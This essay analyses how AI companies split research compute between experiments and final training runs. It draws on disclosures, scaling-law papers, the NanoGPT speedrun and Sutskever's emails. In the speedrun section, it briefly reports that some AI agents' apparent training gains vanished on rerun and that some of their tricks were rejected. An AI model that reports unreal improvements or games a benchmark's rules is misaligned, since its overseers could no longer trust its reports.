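Compute probably grew less than spending. About half of the quarter's bill, $5.0 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If, for illustration, short-term compute cost 50 percent more, $10 billion bought compute that would have cost $8.3 billion at the long-term price. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper dedicated infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed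 and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so each dollar should later buy more FLOP.

### One week of compute at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers measure three things: how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

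These two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research, so between 82 and 88 percent of R&D compute went to everything else. Final runs could have used almost all of that or none of it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't measure the effort that goes into it. The same caution applies to experiments in general, because a team can work for months on a question that takes very little compute to settle.

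A week is also too short to show how a company divides its compute over a year. If a final run takes half of a company's R&D chips for 73 days, it accounts for 10 percent of that year's R&D compute, but a report on any single week would show either 50 percent or zero.

Regular disclosures would fix the timing problem but might not separate final runs from experiments. The format Dean and Larsen propose puts both in a single category for all R&D on capabilities, which takes 64 percent in their made-up example.

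### From spending to importance

One could argue from the spending figures that experiments matter most for progress, because AI companies use most of their R&D compute on them. The full argument has three premises.

1. Companies spend most of their R&D compute on experiments.
2. They divide their compute in the way that brings the most progress.
3. When they do so, whatever gets the most compute contributes the most.

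The estimates support premise 1 only if "experiments" means everything except final runs. If the word means only runs made to learn something, nobody outside the companies knows whether the premise is true. Such runs made up just over a third of experiment compute at the invented company in the first section.

Premise 2 is partly true at best. Companies also want revenue and cheaper models, and they have to guess what an experiment will be worth before they run it. Epoch AI points out that outside estimates of how fast methods improve could shift by close to a factor of ten under different assumptions. Companies have much better data on their own runs, but they probably don't know the returns precisely either.

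If the premise is right, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and give final runs a larger share, because they can copy methods that others have tested. Three companies with such wide error ranges can't show whether they do. MiniMax seems to fit. Its share is the highest of the three, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's, as is MiniMax's when the video models are excluded.

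Premise 3 fails for the marginal claim, which is that the next unit of compute is worth more in experiments. If the next unit were worth more in one use, the company could gain by moving compute there. So a company that divides its compute optimally gets the same value from the next unit in either use, even if one use takes 90 percent of the compute. The better companies are at dividing their compute, the less their spending supports the marginal claim.

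### A simple model of the best split

Spending could still show how strongly methods respond to experiments. The following model is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose the efficiency of a company's methods grows as experiment compute to the power β, and that the company wants the highest effective compute for its next model. If s is the share of R&D compute that goes to experiments, then:

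effective compute ∝ s^β × (1 − s)

This is highest when the next unit adds the same proportion in either use, that is, when β ÷ s = 1 ÷ (1 − s). The best share is therefore:

s = β ÷ (1 + β)

| β | Doubling experiment compute multiplies efficiency by | Best share for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 512 | 90% |

If experiment compute and final runs then grow at the same rate, better methods also account for a share β ÷ (1 + β) of the model's growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. So premise 3 holds here for the methods claim, that most progress comes from better methods. But OpenAI's 90 percent would be the best choice only if β were so large that doubling its experiments made its methods about 500 times as efficient, and no one thinks methods respond nearly that strongly within one generation of models.

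Another model of research makes the gap easier to see. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. The exponent 0.45 is not β, because it governs how fast efficiency grows and not the level it reaches. For a period of fixed length, with labor held constant, the conversion is:

β = 0.45 × ln(factor by which efficiency grows in the period)

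If methods become ten times as efficient between one model and the next, β is about 1.04 and the best share of compute for experiments is 51 percent. For β to reach 9, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. Even if AI did all the research work, so that compute supplied the labor as well and the exponents added up to 1, the best share with a tenfold gain would be about 70 percent.

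### What else could explain the split

Something other than a very high β must explain most of the 90 percent. Low utilization in experiments can't explain it. Low utilization reduces the FLOP that each dollar of experiments buys by the same proportion however the money is split, so it doesn't change the best split in the model.

Part of the explanation is that the remainder also contains synthetic data, abandoned runs and unreleased models. Researchers also use growing amounts of compute to run coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of that use at OpenAI, measured at the company's public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the remainder as on its final runs. If the share of the remainder that went to actual experiments was only as large as in the invented company, the ratio of experiment compute to final-run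 compute falls to about 3.3. In the model, the best value of this ratio is β.

Experiments can also benefit several generations of models. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) may save compute in every later run. If a method helps the next two models as much as the current one, its benefit counts three times and the best ratio becomes 3β. A ratio of 3.3 then requires a β of only 1.1. This assumes that the method doesn't become obsolete and that the company values later models as much as the current one. Final runs have lasting benefits too, because a large model can produce training data for its successors.

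Serving costs also discourage companies from training larger models. Writing a token for a customer takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on, serving has taken about as much compute as training. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, nearly four times as much as on final runs. Making its models twice as large would have roughly doubled both costs if customers had used them just as much, so each extra dollar spent on final runs would have added nearly four dollars in serving costs.

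If the company counts those costs when it chooses the size of its final run, the best ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute rises from β to about 4.75β. The full ratio of nine then requires a β of only about 2. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, because a company can also make a run larger by training on more text, which doesn't raise the cost of serving the model, and because a better model may bring in enough revenue to cover its extra cost.

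## Sweeps, ablations and trial runs, and how far their results hold at larger scale

The models in the previous section treat all experiment compute alike, but researchers can use extra compute to try more settings, repeat runs to rule out luck, test several changes together, or make each test larger. How much they learn about a large run depends on which they choose and what question they are asking.

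### Sweeps

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate or the batch size. In a hyperparameter sweep they train many copies of a model that differ only in such settings, and keep the best. The simplest way to pick the settings is at random. If a fraction q of all possible settings count as good, n random runs find at least one of them with this probability:

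chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Sixty runs with randomly chosen settings have about a 95 percent chance of finding a setting among the best 5 percent. With 120 runs, there is the same chance of finding one among the best 2.5 percent. The extra runs help little if all the settings in the best 5 percent give nearly the same result.

The total compute that trial runs use depends heavily on the size of each run. Sixty runs that each use 1 percent of the final run's compute use 60 percent of it in total, while sixty runs at 0.1 percent use 6 percent. A company that can learn the same thing from the smaller runs saves compute equal to 54 percent of its final run.

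Sweeps of small models need more runs, though. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many random settings. Of the runs with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent of the runs with 134 million. By the formula above, a researcher needs 37 runs of the small model for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good setting, but only 10 of the larger one. The small sweep still uses far less compute. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so one run of the larger model uses as much compute as 1,024 runs of the small one.

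### Telling a real effect from luck

Two runs with identical settings give different results because the model's parameters start from random values and the training text comes in a random order. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model three times and giving it 12 standard tests after each run. Its average scores were 48.2, 48.2 and 48.5 percent, a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

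Many of the improvements researchers look for are no bigger than that. If they run an old and a new method once each, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. To detect a real gain of 0.2 points with reasonable confidence (two standard deviations), they need nine runs of each method. Each run takes about 16 hours on eight chips, so the whole comparison uses about 2,300 chip-hours.

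Sweeps make the problem worse, because the top score among many runs is partly due to luck. If someone trained this model 60 times without changing any setting, the top score would on average be about 0.5 points above the mean. Several of the improvements Zhao and colleagues measured were about that size.

Researchers compared 19 changes to the standard design of a language model with the unchanged version. If none had any effect, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false success would be 62 percent. Six changes looked like improvements, and two still did after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

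A company that runs thousands of parallel experiments can select many useless ideas by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really help, and its test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the useless ones. It ends up with 16 good ideas and 49 useless ones. If it repeats the test on those 65, it keeps about 13 good ideas and two or three useless ones, for only 6.5 percent more compute. Repeating the test therefore removes most of the lucky results with little extra compute, but it doesn't filter out ideas that help small models and fail in large ones, because their benefit in small models is real.

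### Ablations and combinations

The result of an ablation depends on which other components are in place, so testing each component separately isn't enough. But testing every combination soon takes too much compute.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) built a reinforcement learning method from eight components. Testing every combination of including or omitting each component would take 256 runs, or about four million GPU-hours at 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The researchers instead compared options one at a time in short runs, combined the best ones, and then removed each component in turn from the finished method. This last step takes nine runs, including one of the full method, or 144,000 GPU-hours.

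The two stages produced different results for some components. One component calculates the model's last layer with more precise numbers. Adding it to the early version of the method raised the highest success rate that the researchers expected training to reach from 52 to 61 percent. Removing it from the finished method made little difference, but it helped again in a larger model with a different design. A researcher who had seen only the removal test might have dropped the component to save effort.

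The benefits of components don't simply add up, so the short separate tests were not enough. Testing components in combination takes extra compute, but it provides information that no number of separate tests can.

### Trial runs

By the time a company does a trial run, it has already chosen its method and wants to know whether anything will break.

In March 2024 interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies said that engineers remove most bugs in smaller versions of a model first, so large runs lose little time to them. This works for ordinary coding errors, which appear at any size, but some other faults appear only when the model is bigger or has trained for longer.

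HybridNorm, which changes where the model rescales the numbers passing between its layers, was one of the two improvements that had passed Zhao and colleagues' strict test. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with it, the numbers grew out of control and training collapsed. This happened with all three random starts they tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Two other methods that had trained without trouble at the smaller size, although with poor results, also collapsed at three billion parameters, at steps 5,800 and 18,300.

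A trial run covering the first tenth of the steps would have revealed the problem with HybridNorm but not with the other two methods. A run covering the first third would have ended just before the last method first showed signs of trouble, at around step 15,000. The researchers kept all settings fixed, so better settings might have prevented the collapses, but a company would still have to discover that it needed them.

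A trial run that costs 5 percent as much as the final run is worth the expense if more than one in twenty such trials prevents a failure that would waste the whole final run. In practice, a failed run usually wastes less than its full cost because engineers can restart from a saved copy. The delay may be the larger loss when tens of thousands of chips sit idle.

### From a ladder of sizes to a forecast

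To predict a large run, researchers usually train a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, and fit a curve to the results. Lourie and colleagues use the most common formula:

loss = irreducible loss + a ÷ parametersᵇ + c ÷ tokensᵈ

The irreducible loss would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and the researchers estimate it, along with a, b, c and d, from the runs. A careful version of the procedure goes like this:

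1. Train models at several sizes, with more text for the larger ones.
2. Sweep the settings at each size and keep the best runs.
3. Fit the formula to those runs.
4. Predict the loss of a larger model, train that model, and compare.
5. If the prediction holds, use the curve for a still larger one.

Earlier researchers had concluded that such curves are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. When they tried four settings at each model size, they saw no curve, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the curve was clear but gave weak predictions, and with 256 it was accurate. By their figures, 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters use about a third as much compute as a single run of a billion-parameter model.

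The curves held up to 268 million parameters, a run with 64 times the compute of the largest one in the fit. Beyond that the forecasts became unreliable. When the researchers built several separate ladders, each with 128 runs at the same sizes, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which matters more the further a forecast extends. So the finding supports forecasts for runs with 10 to 100 times the compute of those in the fit, but gives little support for forecasting a frontier run from tiny models.

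### Methods that change places

A ladder also lets researchers compare two methods by their curves. For example, two hypothetical methods might both have an irreducible loss of 1.7. With method X, the rest of the loss is 1.0 at the smallest size and shrinks by 20 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. With method Y, it starts at 1.1 and shrinks by 25 percent.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss with X | Loss with Y |
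|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 2.16 |

X beats Y in a single test at the smallest size and in another at ten times that size, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03, which suggests that Y will overtake it at larger sizes. But if chance moves each result by 0.03, a trend from two sizes proves very little. More sizes and more repeats at each size make it possible to see the crossing before paying for the large run.

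Lourie and colleagues compared two designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which place the rescaling step before or after each part of a layer. Researchers had needed almost three years to settle which was better. The new comparison took 1,535 small runs, which together used less compute than five runs of a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm did better at every size tested and was easier to tune. But when Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own irreducible loss, the forecast curves crossed at some larger size, beyond which post-norm was ahead. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, in line with current practice, relying on judgment as well as the forecast.

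Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when moving from 1.2 billion to three billion parameters. Seven changes that had raised the score at the smaller size also raised it at the larger one, and two that had clearly lowered it did so again. But the order among the seven changed completely. The best at 1.2 billion came sixth at three billion, and the best at three billion had not been statistically distinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion. Because each method had only one run at the larger size, part of the change in order must be luck. Small tests seem useful for rejecting bad ideas but much less reliable for picking the best of several good ones.

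Rejecting ideas early is risky because some methods work only in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. AttnRes, one of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, lets each layer draw on the outputs of earlier ones. It lowered the score by about six points. The research team at the Chinese developer Kimi, which invented AttnRes, had worked with much larger models. The method may have failed in the trial because of the difference in size or because Zhao and colleagues used a simpler variant, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

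Sholto Douglas, a researcher who has worked on frontier models, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that researchers have long lists of ideas and test them at several model sizes, but never know whether a trend will continue as models get larger. He added that changes that help small models can hurt large ones.

People inside the companies disagree about how much smaller experiments could speed up their work. Forethought asked the five researchers to imagine that their company had gained 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and to estimate how much faster experimental work would go if these copies ran experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher said 5 percent, another said 15 to 20 percent, and a third said ten times as fast. The other two gave no number but expected a large effect. These guesses about an imaginary company are weak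 evidence, but their range is very wide for people who do this work.

### Carrying settings over

Researchers often use small runs to choose a setting for a large run rather than to forecast its results. In 2021 Yang and colleagues proposed a method for this, maximal update parametrization. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls it a foundational breakthrough. The method adjusts how a model starts and learns according to its width, the number of values each layer handles. The best learning rate then stays about the same as the model gets wider, so researchers can tune the rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

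Later researchers have also fitted formulas for the best training settings. According to the survey, the "Step Law" of Li and colleagues gives the best learning rate and batch size as power laws of the number of parameters and the amount of text. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats fitting and transfer as the two basic options for large runs.

Settings tuned in a small trial run carry over to some kinds of larger run better than others. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that performance was slightly worse when the learning rate came from a model of 50 to 58 million parameters, but that the best rate had roughly settled by 136 million. The rate didn't carry over to longer training when the batch size stayed the same. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model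 Training* (2025) found that the best split of training between a high learning rate and a falling one was similar across model sizes.

Shrinking the model may not reduce a sweep's compute enough if each run still trains on as much text as the final run. If the final run will train 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a model with 100 million parameters trained on the same text uses 0.1 percent as much compute, so 60 such runs use 6 percent. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a search over trillions of tokens as requiring prohibitive amounts of compute even with small models, and extrapolates from shorter runs. With 100 billion tokens in each run, the 60 runs would use only 0.06 percent of the final run's compute, but researchers would then have to predict how the best learning rate changes over a hundred times as much text.

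That prediction can be systematically wrong. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the best learning rate for large models and large amounts of text was higher than a straight line fitted to the small runs on logarithmic axes would predict. The damage may be limited, because large models are less sensitive than small ones to their settings, including the learning rate. Settings are therefore probably the easiest thing to carry over from small experiments, and a company can do most of its sweeps at a tiny fraction of full size.

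### Abilities that don't follow the loss

All this assumes that a lower loss means a better model. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same text. They found that this held for pre-norm and post-norm models on a few easy tests.

It failed for some of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, even though all their models learned from the same text.

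| Change | Rise in loss | Fall in average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 2.4% | 16 points |
| SSMax | 3.0% | 6 points |
| AttnRes | 13% | 6 points |

The change with the smallest rise in loss did by far the most damage to the test scores. This mismatch between loss and scores was concentrated in changes, such as sigmoid attention and SSMax, that alter how much weight the model gives each earlier word when predicting the next one. A company can guard against it by testing abilities as well as loss, which takes little compute compared with training.

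However, small models are often too weak for that check to work. They score no better than chance on hard tests, and some abilities improve suddenly as models grow, or get worse before they get better. Earlier work cited by Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 percent of test tasks improve predictably with scale. A company can forecast its next model's loss quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to do a particular job.

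Experiments on training text face a further problem, because a lower loss may only mean that the new text is easier to predict. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to changes in the model and say that small experiments have limited ability to predict the effects of changing the data. This is a serious gap because better text is a major part of algorithmic progress. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) offers a partial remedy, finding that small runs better predicted which text suits a larger model when trained with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. If so, researchers may have chosen the wrong text in some earlier comparisons because their small runs used ordinary learning rates.

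### Long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning doesn't follow the same curve as pretraining, because success rates can't rise above 100 percent and usually level off well below it. Khatri and colleagues describe the results with this formula:

gain in success rate = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. One method may improve faster than another but level off at a lower point.

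Suppose two methods start from a success rate of 20 percent and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway from its starting rate to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent and needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first method is slightly ahead, with 44 percent against 43. The second overtakes it at 5,000, and after 16,000 it leads by 54 percent to 48.

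Khatri and colleagues saw several such reversals. Smaller batches looked better early in training, but larger batches reached higher performance in the end. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its progress at first but improved the final result. Some choices also made training unstable beyond 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which a shorter test would not have revealed.

The researchers could often identify the better method by fitting a curve to each run rather than only comparing scores. They checked their forecasts by continuing the runs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000, and one for a larger model predicted the result at 45,000 from the first 16,000. Three repeats of the same run gave fitted ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so a smaller difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

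Those forecasts cover a factor of two or three in compute, compared with 64 for the pretraining curves of Lourie and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues chose between methods using runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of their longest. A company that wants equally good evidence about a very large reinforcement learning run has to spend a substantial fraction of that run's compute on experiments. Whitfill and Wu's factor x, the gain from extrapolation, would therefore be about 6 at best. Further extrapolation may be possible, but this evidence doesn't show it. The limit matters more as reinforcement learning grows, and Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in such compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

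Mathematics, the main subject of that study, may also be an unusually easy case. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to their own runs and found that the curves' accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the ability tested. They also trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So a company can't assume that a training method that broadened one model's abilities will do the same for its next model.

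The direction of a result can depend on how researchers measure it. In most of the cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, training made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training raised the Qwen model's success rate on the first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

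### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of what small experiments can achieve comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips in the shortest time. The starting model had 124 million parameters. According to a July analysis by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, contestants set 82 successive records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speedup. The average record cut the time by only about 4 percent.

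At 40 percent utilization, an 86-second run of this kind uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 400 million times as large. It is very unlikely that all the gains carry over to that scale, which would mean that a few dozen volunteers with modest budgets had made frontier training 33 times as efficient in two years.

Most of the ideas came from outside the competition. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, by the origin of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas a further factor of 3.0, and newly invented ones a further 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for only about a seventh of the total. The early contestants were largely catching up with methods that researchers elsewhere already used, so a company at the frontier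 could gain little from their results.

The competition also measures time rather than operations. A contestant can win by making the same calculation run faster on those eight chips, for example with better software for moving data. That is useful, but it raises utilization without reducing the compute that training needs, and a run on 100,000 chips has different bottlenecks. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since GPT-2's original training in 2019. One is a 707-fold cut in time on the same hardware. The other, from Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, is a cut in cost of about 75-fold.

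Some gains have carried over to larger models. One of the first records introduced Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Zhao and colleagues tested two other methods that contestants had adopted early. QK-norm, which rescales some of the numbers a model uses to compare words, raised the average test score by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at three billion. ReLU², a simple function inside each layer, raised it by 0.5 and 0.9 points at those sizes. But contestants had taken both methods from earlier research, so these results are evidence that good general methods work at several sizes, not that the competition discovered them. For inventions late in the competition, such as an attention method called Paired Head Attention, METR names no large model that uses them.

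Other gains seem to depend on the exact rules. METR's July analysis also describes AI agents' attempts to improve on record 78, at a cost of up to $10,000 per agent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR reran the code. The best agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The GPT-5.5 agent tried around 650 versions. The competition's maintainer judged that about half to 60 percent of these gains would be acceptable, and rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model once the loss had almost reached the target. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs," which would be less useful for other models.

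Human contestants got further with little compute. Two of the most successful told METR that they had each spent a total of about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, enough for several thousand runs at recent speeds if a chip costs $2.50 an hour. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. That makes sense for a task where a full-size test takes two minutes, but a company has to pay for increasingly large tests before it can trust the same idea in a frontier run.

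The 1.6-fold gain from inventions is a better starting point than 33 for guessing how much the competition has added at the frontier, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Many of the later inventions may not help a large model. Muon could help more there than it did in the competition if its benefit grows with scale, but only runs at much larger sizes can measure that.

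## The argument that the largest runs matter most

Small experiments can't show how every method will behave at full size, so a company might learn more by putting its compute into a few very large runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, made this case in an email of 12 June 2017 to Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and a third recipient whose name OpenAI redacted. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a reply to one of Musk's legal filings. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection, combines such posts with emails from the lawsuit.

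Sutskever wrote that a company can use compute to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments in parallel, and that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." He argued that when each run had to fit on one machine, Google could use its extra chips only to do more runs, so university labs could still compete. Then engineers learned to join hundreds of chips, and could finish a run 100 times larger in about the same time. When he wrote this, OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2. Sutskever expected that moving from one-against-one matches to the full five-against-five game would mean fewer experiments, each at least ten times as large.

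The 95 percent figure is Sutskever's estimate. He showed no calculation, and in the same email he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. OpenAI did his "big experiments" mainly to learn how to build the next system, so they were not final training runs. The email therefore supports large experiments over small ones, but it does not establish that a company should put its next chips into the model it plans to release.

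The argument has three premises:

1. Large runs reveal things that small runs can't.
2. Running many small experiments gives little advantage.
3. The speed of one big experiment sets the pace of research.

### Do large runs reveal what small ones can't?

Some faults appear only in larger runs, such as the training collapses in the previous section, and the ranking of some methods changes as runs grow. But researchers have found some of the most important ideas with little hardware. Sutskever himself gave two examples in a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI, was trained on two GPUs. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs.

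Google's researchers published the transformer paper in June 2017, the month of Sutskever's email. In a July email, also published by OpenAI, he wrote that OpenAI's cluster had 600 GPUs and that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000. OpenAI could have run the largest transformer experiment on roughly a tenth of its chips, but it had not thought of the transformer.

Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with increasing compute, and Sutskever agreed. A company with 50 promising ideas may not be able to tell from small runs which one is the next transformer. The premise seems right about confirming ideas but doubtful about finding them.

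### Do many small experiments help?

If university labs could compete with Google, then the ability to do more runs can't have been decisive. But in his July email, Sutskever credited Google Brain's "impressive results" over the previous year to having ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else. He also mentioned that Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to find a better design for an image classifier, a job that normally takes a lot of researchers' time. Such a search trains many candidate models, so it is an example of useful parallel experiments.

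Small gains also multiply, so twenty independent improvements of 4 percent each make training about 2.2 times as efficient. A company that tests only a few big ideas would miss them. Gains of that size are hard to distinguish from chance and may disappear in a larger model, but a company can check all twenty together in one larger run. If each small test uses 0.1 percent of the final run's compute and the combined check uses 5 percent, the whole program uses 7 percent. Most of that goes to the combined check, although researchers find the improvements in the small tests. A real program would use more compute, because many ideas fail and researchers have to repeat tests.

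### Does the speed of one big run set the pace?

Researchers often need the result of one run before they can plan the next, so shorter runs allow more rounds of learning. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He thought that when runs take longer, people can't keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and that when runs are shorter, they move to a bigger model. Runs of 7 to 10 days allow 36 to 52 rounds a year, while runs of 90 days allow four.

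This rule counts against the very largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5, so a run of 7 to 10 days on the same chips would use 4 to 11 percent as much compute. Read together, the 2017 emails support running near-frontier experiments that finish in about a week, rather than thousands of tiny runs or a single enormous one. A company that followed this advice would spend heavily on large experiments, and final runs could be a small share of its spending, as they were at OpenAI in 2024.

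Sutskever cited a Facebook paper in which training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256. But extra chips save much less time once a run has reached its critical batch size. Beyond that point, wanting faster results is a weak reason to concentrate still more chips on one run of a given size.

### What Sutskever came to think

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," because the supply of new text on the internet is limited, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). By 2025 he had left OpenAI and was running a smaller company, SSI. In the interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought that a new age of research had begun, "just with big computers." He doubted that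 another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

He argued that research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious that you need the absolutely largest amount of compute ever." He added that a company trying to build the best system benefits from much more compute, especially when its competitors all use the same approach.

His view of what the next increase in size would bring had changed. In 2017 he wanted OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially, but in 2025 he thought the leading companies had more than enough compute to test a new idea, and that there were more companies than ideas. He suggested that companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since a larger pretraining run was sure to give them something and research might not.

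Much of his position had stayed the same, though. In February 2016 he had written that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that big clusters were worth having but "play a less important role." In July 2017 he still listed several missing ideas. He compared fast computers to a particle accelerator, which physicists need to make discoveries but which doesn't make physics a matter of hardware. These statements are consistent if research needs a certain minimum of compute and, beyond that, depends mostly on ideas. By his rough conversion, 64 GPUs from 2017 equal about two of today's, so the 5,000 he wanted that July would equal about 160, which a small company can afford.

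Sutskever still preferred concentrating compute to running many experiments in parallel, though he now wanted to concentrate it on one different approach, at less than the largest possible scale. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the big companies' compute becomes "fragmented" because they divide it among many projects and kinds of model.

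Each position suited his employer at the time. OpenAI needed money for chips in 2017, and SSI had to persuade people in 2025 that it could compete with fewer chips. Some of his forecasts have also been badly wrong. In July 2017, for example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His experience makes his opinions worth hearing, but the models that companies have since trained are better evidence.

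### GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue this pattern. Instead, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

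Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better post-training. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to train models to reason, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind, so the final run costs about one-ninth as much.

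Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Each reinforcement learning experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model, and good training tasks take time to design. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, so OpenAI had reason to hurry. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. These explanations are all inferences from outside the company.

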